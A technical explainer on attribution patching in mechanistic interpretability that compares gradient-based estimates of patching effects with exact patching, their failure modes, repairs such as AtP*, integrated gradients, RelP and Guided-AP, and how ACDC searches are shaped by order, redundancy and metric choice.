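Guo and colleagues found that gradients predict the effects of small edits almost perfectly and those of large edits poorly. Patching is often a large edit, because it replaces an activation with its value from a different input. Researchers still use gradients to choose patching targets, because one calculation scores every component. The resulting rankings include many of the components that matter, but omit certain kinds much more often than others.

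### The formula and its cost

Let *a* be a component's activation in the run that the researcher wants to patch, and *d* the amount by which the patch would change it. Let *M* be the output metric as a function of this one activation. The exact effect of the patch is $M(a+d) - M(a)$, and finding it means running the rest of the network again with the new value. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing *M* with its tangent at *a*:

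$$M(a+d) - M(a) \;\approx\; d^{\top}\,\nabla M(a)$$

For a vector, such as the output of an attention head, this means multiplying the change in each entry by the metric's derivative with respect to that entry, then adding the products.

Gradient estimates save computation because one backward pass produces the derivatives for every activation. The pass starts at the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the first layer. Two forward passes, one on each input, supply all the values of *d*. Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, would take about 30,000 times as much computation as these three passes.

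A linear estimate also leaves out all interactions between components, so a layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. The layer's exact effect can differ from the sum of its heads' exact effects because the heads interact.

Nanda compared gradient estimates of patching effects with the exact effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for the outputs of single heads and for the queries, keys and values inside them, but badly for the first MLP and for the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its update. Part of the reason is LayerNorm, which rescales this vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. A small patch barely affects the rescaling, but replacing the whole vector can change it a lot. The first MLP seems to extend the table that turns tokens into vectors. Tokens are discrete, so a straight line from one token's vector to another's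 passes through values that the network never normally encounters.

### A worked example

Suppose that *M* is the logistic function, $M(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The component's activation is 4, and the patch would change it to 0, so *d* = −4. The exact effect is

$$M(0) - M(4) = 0.500 - 0.982 = -0.482.$$

At 4 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of only 0.0177, so the estimate is

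$$-4 \times 0.0177 = -0.071.$$

Suppose a second component has an effect that is linear and equals −0.10. Its estimate is exact, so it ranks above the first component, although its true effect is about a fifth as large. A researcher who could study only one of the two would use this ranking to pick the one with the smaller effect.

The first component is saturated, meaning it sits where the curve is flat. Patching in the other direction, from 0 to 4, has an exact effect of +0.482. But the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is +1.00, about twice the true value. The gradient therefore underestimates a component's effect when the component is saturated before the patch and overestimates it when the patch moves the component into saturation. For this reason alone, a study that noises clean runs may rank a component very differently from one that denoises corrupted runs.

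### Edges: a good selection from poor estimates

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges. A component's input is the sum of what arrives along its incoming edges, so the derivative with respect to each edge equals the derivative with respect to the input. One backward pass is therefore still enough. To build a circuit, they ranked the edges by the absolute size of the estimate and kept the top *k*.

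They measured how well the method recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, across all values of *k*. On two of three tasks it did better than ACDC, the search that patches edges exactly.

They also compared the estimates with exact effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that the estimates are about twice as large as the real effects. That inference is doubtful because, given this slope and R², the estimated and exact effects are about equally spread out, so the slope is low mainly because the two are weakly correlated. However, the clearest outliers were overestimates, all on edges that start at the token embeddings.

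Recovery can be good even when R² is low, because it depends only on which edges rank near the top. Suppose that three edges in a circuit have exact effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three edges outside it have none. If the estimates are 2.0, 0.3 and 0.4 for the circuit edges and zero for the others, the single overestimate lowers R² to 0.13, but the three circuit edges still rank highest.

These results support using the estimates to choose edges, but not reporting them as effect sizes. Even the support for choosing edges is limited, because the hand-made circuits used as the standard are imperfect.

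### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but that attribution patching ranks low, and found two common causes.

The first is saturated attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by matching that token's key vector against the current token's query vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of the head's attention. If only one token's score changes, its share follows the logistic curve exactly. So when a head puts 98% of its attention on one token, the gradient implies that changing the query or key will have almost no effect. But substituting a query or key from another sentence may move the attention to a different token. In Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, many of the components that the estimate ranked far too low were queries and keys in heads with saturated attention.

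Their repair, the QK fix, computes the curved step exactly by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. In the logistic example, this would replace −0.071 with −0.482. Applying the fix to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of +0.2. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is +0.02, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

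To counter this, Kramár and colleagues use a method called GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, then average the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the component's own layer. This helps because blocking the right layer removes one side of the cancellation. In the example, suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.02. The corrected average is (2.0 + 22 × 0.02) / 23, or about 0.11. This is only half the true effect, but it moves the component well up the ranking.

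Attribution patching with both the QK fix and GradDrop is called AtP\*. Most of its improvement on attention components came from the QK fix. GradDrop recovered a few neurons that the plain estimate had badly underrated. In two of the three most striking cases, the direct effect was more than five times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

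GradDrop requires one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a component's effects may cancel on one prompt but often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. For whole layers, they suggest exact patching if there is enough compute, since there are few layers to test and the linear estimate is less reliable for them.

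### Averaging gradients along a path

Another repair is to measure the slope at several points instead of one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, took this idea from integrated gradients, an earlier method for finding which input tokens drive a prediction. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs in *m* steps, run the network on each blend, and average the gradients. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

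$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of *u*, $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss (usually the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of *v*, and *z* and *z′* are the two sets of embeddings.

In the logistic example, using five steps means measuring the slope at inputs of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The average slope is 0.097, so the estimate becomes −0.388. This is still too small in magnitude, but the component now ranks above its linear rival. In a real network, the steps interpolate between input embeddings, so each component's own activation may not move in a straight line, and averaging is not guaranteed to bring the estimate closer to the exact effect. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which requires five forward and backward passes for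 the gradients instead of one.

They tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small and judged circuits by faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. The gain was clearest on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Plain attribution patching produced a completely unfaithful circuit until it had 1,000 edges, partly because it underrated the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, without which the circuit could not work. Integrated gradients gave that edge a high score. Neither method did well on IOI. Measured with the logit difference, the circuits from both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

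Greater accuracy alone does not explain the gain from integrated gradients. The correlation between its estimates and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and higher than for plain attribution patching. But its total error was not consistently smaller, and over the full list of edges, attribution patching's ranking was closer to the exact one. Integrated gradients matched the exact ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges. That part of the ranking matters most for selection, because a few essential edges can determine whether a circuit works at all.

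The method is still commonly used. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used it with five steps to score every edge of GPT-2 small, after a newer variant designed to reduce saturation did much worse in a pilot. Elimadi could not rule out a bug in the implementation of the variant, so the pilot is weak evidence about the variant itself.

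### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) needs no extra passes. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference *d* but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that explains a network's output by passing shares of it back through the layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses RelP, describes it as changing only the backward pass.

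Most of the changes treat certain quantities as constants. For LayerNorm, RelP freezes the scaling factor, so the rescaling becomes linear. GELU, the function that GPT-2's neurons apply to their input, multiplies its input *x* by Φ(*x*), which rises from near 0 for very negative inputs to near 1 for large positive ones. RelP holds Φ(*x*) constant and uses it as the slope.

This removes some errors but not those caused by saturation. If a patch moves a neuron's input from 2 to 0, its output changes by −1.95. The gradient estimate is −2.17, while RelP gives the exact value. But if the patch switches the neuron on, moving its input from −2 to 2, the output rises by 2.0. The gradient estimate is −0.34, which has the wrong sign, and the RelP estimate is only +0.09. RelP would therefore still miss a neuron that is off in the run where the calculation starts and on in the other.

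Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 IOI prompts in eight models. The table shows each estimate's correlation with the exact effects for four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
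| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models and for the residual stream. For attention outputs, plain attribution patching worked well in most models, and in GPT-2 small it was slightly better than RelP. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the table, neither estimate is reliable. The test focuses on whole-layer outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had already found attribution patching weakest. It is therefore good evidence for RelP on large components, but it doesn't show how much RelP would help with single neurons or heads.

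A second experiment used small components, SAE features. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits selected by RelP were about as faithful on held-out data as those selected by integrated gradients with ten steps.

RelP's main drawback is that the researcher must choose rules to suit the model's architecture, and the choice can affect which components it finds. If the researcher chooses a rule that treats attention weights as constants, RelP gives no credit to components for changing where a head attends, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit work. Jafari and colleagues did not use this rule in their experiments.

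### A metric for which every score is zero

All these methods assume that the metric has a useful gradient, but KL divergence, a popular metric, has none at the point where attribution patching measures it. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers like it because it captures any change in the model's output, so it suits every task. Conmy and colleagues recommended it for exact patching.

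But the KL divergence between the unmodified model's output and itself is zero, and KL divergence is never negative. The unmodified model is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching multiplies each *d* by that gradient, so every component scores zero, however large its real effect. Syed and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and used task-specific metrics instead.

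Elimadi had the same problem when measuring how much individual SAE features affect the model's whole output distribution, and solved it by actually zeroing each of the 100 features with the highest attribution scores. Integrated gradients also avoids the problem because it computes most of its gradients at blended inputs, where the divergence is no longer zero.

A researcher would notice if every score were exactly zero. But rounding errors can turn the zeros into tiny numbers that a program will rank like any others, which could make the problem harder to spot.

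### What the errors do to a study's conclusions

If a study patches its shortlisted components exactly before reporting them, it will catch overestimates but not underestimates. The published account will therefore include few components that don't matter, but may omit some that do. The omitted ones will tend to be queries and keys in heads with sharply focused attention, components whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other, and parts of the first layer. A claim that some head matters is therefore safer than a claim that no other head does. If a study reports a circuit straight from the estimates, overestimates like those that Syed and colleagues found will also stay in the circuit.

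Exact patching can also miss redundancy that a researcher would want to know about. Nanda noticed that attribution patching tends to flag heads involved in backup behaviour in the IOI task, even where the model compensates for the patch and the exact effect is small. These heads count as false positives if attribution patching is judged against exact single-component effects.

Errors also matter near the cut-off. Suppose a study keeps every component with an estimate above 0.05. A component with a true effect of 0.08 and an estimate of 0.04 is left out, while one with a true effect of 0.03 and an estimate of 0.06 is kept. Running exact patching on the kept components will correct the second estimate but won't recover the first component. The strongest few components are usually still selected despite errors of this size. In a circuit with hundreds of edges, many lie close to the cut-off,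 and whether they are included depends on the estimation method and the sample of prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a score for flagging doubtful estimates, based on the next term of the same expansion.

Kramár and colleagues provide a way to limit how much a study can have missed, without patching every component individually. They patch random subsets of the components and record the effect of each subset, so each run provides information about every component. To estimate one component's effect, they take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. If subsets with a certain neuron lower the metric by 0.31 on average and subsets without it lower it by 0.30, that neuron's effect is about 0.01.

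They then choose a threshold and test, for each component outside the shortlist, whether the data rule out an effect at least that large. The smallest threshold ruled out for every such component is an upper bound on the largest effect the ranking missed, at a stated confidence level such as 99%. In one of their examples, with a shortlist of 1,024 components, the procedure found the largest missed component fairly early. In another, where the ranking had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they added samples.

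The bound assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up. This assumption fails when one component can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, so patching one does nothing and patching both lowers the metric by 1. If each component has a 10% chance of being in a subset, the procedure gives each head an apparent effect of about 0.1. With a threshold above 0.1, the procedure would classify both heads as unimportant, even though the model needs at least one of them to do the task.

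## Detecting and correcting a bad gradient estimate

Kramár and colleagues compute a bound on how large a missed component can be, but the bound doesn't identify which estimates are wrong. A researcher who knew which were wrong could patch those components exactly and trust the other estimates. Two papers from 2026, which share two authors, try to identify the wrong estimates. The earlier one calculates each estimate's likely error from second derivatives, and the later one measures the error on a sample of components and extrapolates.

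### Curvature along the patch

A gradient estimate follows the tangent to the metric, so it goes wrong when the metric curves. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang write the error as the next term of the Taylor expansion plus a remainder:

$$M(a+d) - M(a) - d^{\top}\nabla M(a) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}H\,d + \Phi(d)$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation's entries, and $d^{\top}Hd$ is the curvature in the direction of the patch. Doubling the size of the patch multiplies the curvature term by four and the upper bound on the remainder Φ by eight, so correcting for curvature should work best on small patches.

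The full Hessian of a 768-entry vector has almost 590,000 entries, but the formula uses only the Hessian-vector product *Hd*. To compute it, one computes the gradient, takes its dot product with *d*, and differentiates the result. This takes one forward and two backward passes.

Adding half of $d^{\top}Hd$ to the gradient estimate gives the corrected estimate. Zhang and Wang also use the size of this correction, relative to the original estimate, as a reliability score:

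$$R = \frac{|d^{\top}H\,d|}{2\,|d^{\top}\nabla M(a)|}$$

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, while a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate.

In the logistic example, the patch from 4 to 0 had an estimated effect of −0.071 and a true effect of −0.482. The second derivative at 4 is −0.0170, so the correction is ½ × 16 × (−0.0170) = −0.136. The score is 0.136 / 0.071, or about 1.9, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag components. The corrected estimate is −0.207, still less than half the true effect, because the curve bends more sharply further along the patch.

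The multi-step version divides the patch into *K* equal steps, computes the slope and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. With four steps, starting at 4, 3, 2 and 1, it gives −0.479. The error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*², while the computation grows in proportion to *K*.

The score can also miss a bad estimate. For the reverse patch, from 0 to 4, the estimate was +1.00 and the true effect was +0.482. The score is still zero, because the logistic curve has no curvature at 0. Four steps would give +0.491, but a researcher who corrects only flagged components would not run them.

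*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) takes the gradient at the midpoint of the patch, and the gap between this estimate and the ordinary one can serve as another check. In the example, the midpoint estimates for the two directions are −0.42 and +0.42, while the ordinary estimates are −0.071 and +1.00, so the check detects both errors. It needs an extra forward and backward pass for each component, because only that component should be at its halfway value.

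### How well the correction works

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in a gradient estimate comes from the rest of the network, not from the component's own activation function. For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

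Zhang and Wang conclude that local repairs such as AtP\* are incomplete. Their evidence is convincing for neurons, but it has little bearing on the QK fix for queries and keys, because within attention they tested only head outputs.

The table gives the error of the estimates for some of the models and tasks tested. This is the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects. Effects are measured on the log-probability of the correct token.

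| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, year ranges | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on IOI in most models, but on Pythia-410M a single correction more than doubles the error. The patches in that model are so large that the remainder outweighs the curvature term, and the estimate overshoots. Taking several steps fixes the overshoot but leaves an error of 18%.

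The factual-recall results are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients on one head at a time, moving only that head's activation between its two values. With enough steps, this should reproduce the exact effect. On Gemma-2-2B, the error after ten steps was still 40.6%, compared with 40.7% for their own method. The two methods also nearly agreed on factual recall in Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Such close agreement between two approximations of the same path integral suggests that both have probably converged, so the remaining error may not be due to curvature. One possibility is that the estimates and the exact patches measured slightly different interventions.

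Correcting a head's gradient estimate can bring its rank closer to the exact one. On 50 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 (L4H11 in the paper) had an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked 27th, and its reliability score was 1.32. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

The gradient ranking was otherwise very good. Its top 15, top 20 and top 26 each missed only head 4.11 from the corresponding exact-patching list. A study could therefore report 95% agreement with exact patching and still omit the seventh most important head. Even after the correction, 4.11 stayed outside the top ten.

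### How useful the flag is

On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang counted an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. The threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of 3,600 heads and neurons. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. For every 1,000 components, that means 400 flags, of which 144 are correct, and about 18 bad estimates missed.

Many of the false alarms probably involve components that hardly matter. The score divides by the gradient estimate, so it can be high when both the estimate and the correction are negligible. When Zhang and Wang split components into quarters by the size of the patch or of the true effect, the score separated bad estimates from good ones almost perfectly in all but the smallest quarter.

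The number of flags also depends on which components one tests. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7%. A threshold that worked for one set of components may have different error rates on another.

A bigger problem is that correcting the estimate for a single component takes more computation than finding the exact effect. Patching the component takes one forward pass, while the Hessian-vector product used for the correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes.

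Zhang and Wang describe how to avoid this by computing one product for all components together and giving each component its share. But each share then also includes the component's interactions with all the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B on IOI. With all 1,152 heads included, a head's combined interaction terms were a median of 77 times as large as its own curvature.

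They also timed the correction on individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B. On IOI, correcting the 256 neurons with the largest estimates took 18.7 seconds per layer and left a total error of 1.32% of the total effect. Exactly patching the top neurons took 2.6 seconds and left an error of 1.29%. Exact patching was also faster and more accurate on the other two tasks, factual recall and subject-verb agreement. The reliability score may still be useful for deciding what to patch, but given these results, there is little reason to correct a neuron's estimate instead of patching the neuron.

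### Learning the error from a pilot sample

Zhang and colleagues developed Guided-AP, which uses exact patches to measure errors in gradient estimates. Each exact patch gives a component's true effect, and subtracting the gradient estimate from that effect gives the estimate's error. If other components have similar errors, the same measurement can improve their estimates too.

On a single prompt, many of the errors share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors in the same direction in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, Guided-AP works as follows:

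1. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates, divide the ranking into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
2. Patch the pilot neurons exactly and take the median of their errors.
3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.

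The median matters because a few errors are very large. Suppose five neurons have errors of −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and −0.50, whose absolute values total 0.58. Shifting all five estimates by the median error, −0.02, reduces the total to 0.50. Shifting them by the mean, −0.116, increases it to 0.77, because the extreme error makes the shift too large for the other four. Patching the extreme neuron exactly and shifting the other four by the median reduces the total to 0.02.

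Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same running time only for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual recall. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

These gains are in the accuracy of the whole list of effects, not in the choice of targets. Both methods found almost all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate also keeps their order from most negative to most positive, so the shift can't correct an underrated neuron's place in that order.

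The gradient estimates for Gemma-2-9B also had small errors before correction, totaling only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. Whether the improvement saves time depends on the desired accuracy. On IOI, getting the error below 1% by patching only the top neurons would take 2,416 exact patches per layer and 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 patches were enough, and this was faster than Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

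### Errors that remain after averaging

Researchers usually average a component's effect over many prompts. This averages out some errors, such as those that Kramár and colleagues traced to cancellation, but not a consistent bias. If a component's error is −0.04 on average, with random variation of 0.05 around that, averaging over 100 prompts shrinks the random part to 0.005 and leaves the −0.04 unchanged.

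Zhang and colleagues found many persistent errors of this kind in the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They split their calibration prompts in half and found that the heads' errors in the two halves had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.81, depending on the model and task. The errors that remained after averaging also mostly had the same sign across heads. Their sum was 81% to 96% of what it would have been if every head had erred in the same direction.

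A researcher can therefore measure a head's average error on some calibration prompts and add it to the head's average estimate on new ones. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. These figures are not comparable with the 17% to 26% above, because they are measured against the uncorrected estimate, while the earlier figures are measured against a method that uses the same amount of computation on exact patches.

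Calibration takes a lot of computation, so which method is better for the same amount of computation depends on how many prompts the researcher plans to analyse. For 100 prompts, patching the top heads exactly was better in every setting. Zhang and colleagues project that, in the settings where the correction helps, it makes up for the computation spent on calibration after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

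The correction doesn't always help. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it made estimates of the average effects 52% less accurate, and on subject-verb agreement it did not clearly improve them in either model. A correction reduces the error only if it has the same sign as the error and is less than twice as large. It probably failed here because Zhang and colleagues calibrated mainly on heads and prompts with large estimates. Suppose a head's average error is −0.02, but −0.06 on prompts where its estimate is unusually large. Calibrating on those prompts would change its average error from −0.02 to +0.04.

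A researcher also has to decide which heads to patch exactly on each new prompt, based on the size of each head's errors rather than their average. Suppose one head's error is +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, while another's is always −0.1. The first head's errors average zero, so no fixed correction will help, but exact patching removes a large error on every prompt. The second head doesn't need exact patching because adding −0.1 corrects its estimate.

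Guided-AP therefore fits a separate model to predict the size of each head's error. With 16 exact patches per prompt and 10,000 prompts, choosing heads by predicted error gave 12% less error than patching the heads with the largest estimates on IOI in Qwen3-8B, but 29% more on the same task in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual recall, it gave about 20% more error in both models. Large estimates often have large errors, which makes it hard to improve on simply patching the heads with the largest estimates.

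### Why checking the top of the ranking is not enough

A study that patches its top 256 components exactly can measure the error in each of their gradient estimates. Zhang and colleagues found that these errors were a poor guide to the errors in the other estimates. When they shifted the unpatched estimates by the median error of the top-ranked neurons instead of the pilot sample's median error, the error increased in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

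Medical researchers have the same problem, called verification bias, when the patients who get the definitive test are mainly those who screened positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of these have cancer.

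Among the people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan detects about 57% of cancers. If nobody with a normal scan had been biopsied, the detection rate would have appeared to be 100%.

If a researcher patches only the components that the gradient estimate ranks highest, every component with a confirmed effect will be one it ranked highly, so the estimate will appear to have missed nothing.

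Random sampling from the whole ranking avoids this bias, but a small sample will rarely contain an important component that the estimate missed. If the estimate badly underestimates the importance of ten of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, a pilot sample of 64 has about a 4% chance of including any of them. The sample can therefore show the typical error, which is enough for the median shift, but it can't rule out a few unusually large errors.

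The reliability score is more useful here because it can flag suspicious components anywhere in the ranking. A researcher could use part of the budget to run exact patches on flagged components far below the cut-off. In GPT-2 small, this would have found head 4.11 at rank 27, but it would still miss components whose metric has little curvature at the starting point.

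## Searching with exact patching

A researcher can avoid estimation errors by patching every candidate and measuring the result. Selection can still distort the conclusions, because a component's effect depends on which other components are intact when it is patched, what replaces its activation, and how the researcher scores the output. Two searches can therefore measure every effect correctly and still select different targets.

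### How ACDC works

ACDC, the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, prunes a network one edge at a time:

1. Start with the full graph *G* of the network's edges and a copy, *H*, to prune. Choose a threshold τ.
2. Sort the components from the output back to the input.
3. Take the first component and one of its incoming edges. Replace the value on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, which gives a trial graph *H′*.
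4. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model, using KL divergence. If $D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every other edge, leaving all earlier deletions in place.

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. On the task of documenting Python functions, ACDC with a threshold of 0.095 deleted 1,343 of a small model's 1,377 edges. The remaining circuit had a divergence of 1.2 from the full model, about 13 times the threshold.

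### Redundant components

Step 5 makes the result depend on the order of the search. Conmy and colleagues show this with a toy transformer in which two heads, A and B, both output 1, and a later MLP computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - A - B).$$

The output is 1 if either head is active and 0 otherwise. Zeroing A or B alone doesn't change the output, but zeroing both reduces it to 0.

| Search | Measured effect of A | Measured effect of B | Components kept |
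| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, restoring each before testing the next | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Greedy, A first | 0 | 1 | B |
| Greedy, B first | 1 | 0 | A |

All six measurements are exact, but a researcher who saw only the second row might report that the model relies on B and ignores A, although the two heads are interchangeable. By default, ACDC tests the higher-numbered heads in a layer first, so it would keep the lower-numbered of two such heads, even though the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. In a real model, Conmy and colleagues got better results on a task about continuing repeated sequences by testing the heads in the opposite order.

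Gradients don't help in the toy case, because the MLP's output is flat when both heads are active. The gradient method that Conmy and colleagues tested found neither head.

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a real example of redundancy, since they take over when all three Name Mover Heads are removed. Wang and colleagues still measured large direct effects for the Name Mover Heads because path patching holds the other heads at their original values, so the backups can't respond.

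Real backups usually replace only part of what an ablated head contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups replaced about 70%. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and its backups replace 70% of that, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.6. The head would rank below one that adds 0.8 and has no backup.

To look for missing redundant parts, Wang and colleagues proposed a test of completeness. For any set *K* of components in the circuit *C*, the researcher removes *K* from both the circuit and the full model *M*, then compares their average logit differences, *F*:

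$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If *K* is the set of Name Movers and the circuit omits the backups, the circuit fails while the full model still works, so the gap is large.

An ordinary faithfulness test can miss this problem. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. They found that the simpler circuit was incomplete only when they removed whole classes of heads.

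The 26-head circuit passed that test and another with randomly chosen sets. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap, they found one with a gap of 3.09, 87% of the model's original logit difference. Their circuit therefore also seems to leave out some redundancy.

Nobody can test every set of components, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Patching pairs is more manageable for heads, which form 10,296 pairs in GPT-2 small, but the model's 32,491 edges form about 528 million. A search over pairs would also miss cases where any one of three components could produce the output.

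### The output metric

Wang and colleagues also found two Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the correct name. Whether a study finds them depends on its metric. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentence by swapping a name, after which the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head can't lower that probability by more than 0.03, and their cut-off for flagging a head was a drop of 0.027. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so they missed it using probability. They found both heads using the logit difference, which can fall below zero.

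In ACDC, the logit difference has the opposite effect. When ACDC is set to keep this metric high, it deletes harmful edges because removing them raises the metric. Conmy and colleagues didn't recover the negative heads this way at any threshold. They did recover them with KL divergence, but only at a threshold so low that ACDC also kept several heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit.

The metric also affected how well ACDC's edges matched the circuits that researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues scored the match on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On the year-range task, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence but 0.46 with the difference in probability between right and wrong years.

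### The source of the replacement activations

A patch tests only for information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark. Patching from the Italian version of the original sentence finds components that handle the language, and may not change those that recall the location.

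Zhang and Nanda flagged only one of the three Name Movers in the screen where they corrupted the second mention of the subject. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the indirect object, they found all three with almost every combination of metric and corruption method. Corrupting the second mention changes which name is the right answer, while corrupting the first mention and the indirect object changes the names that the Name Movers copy.

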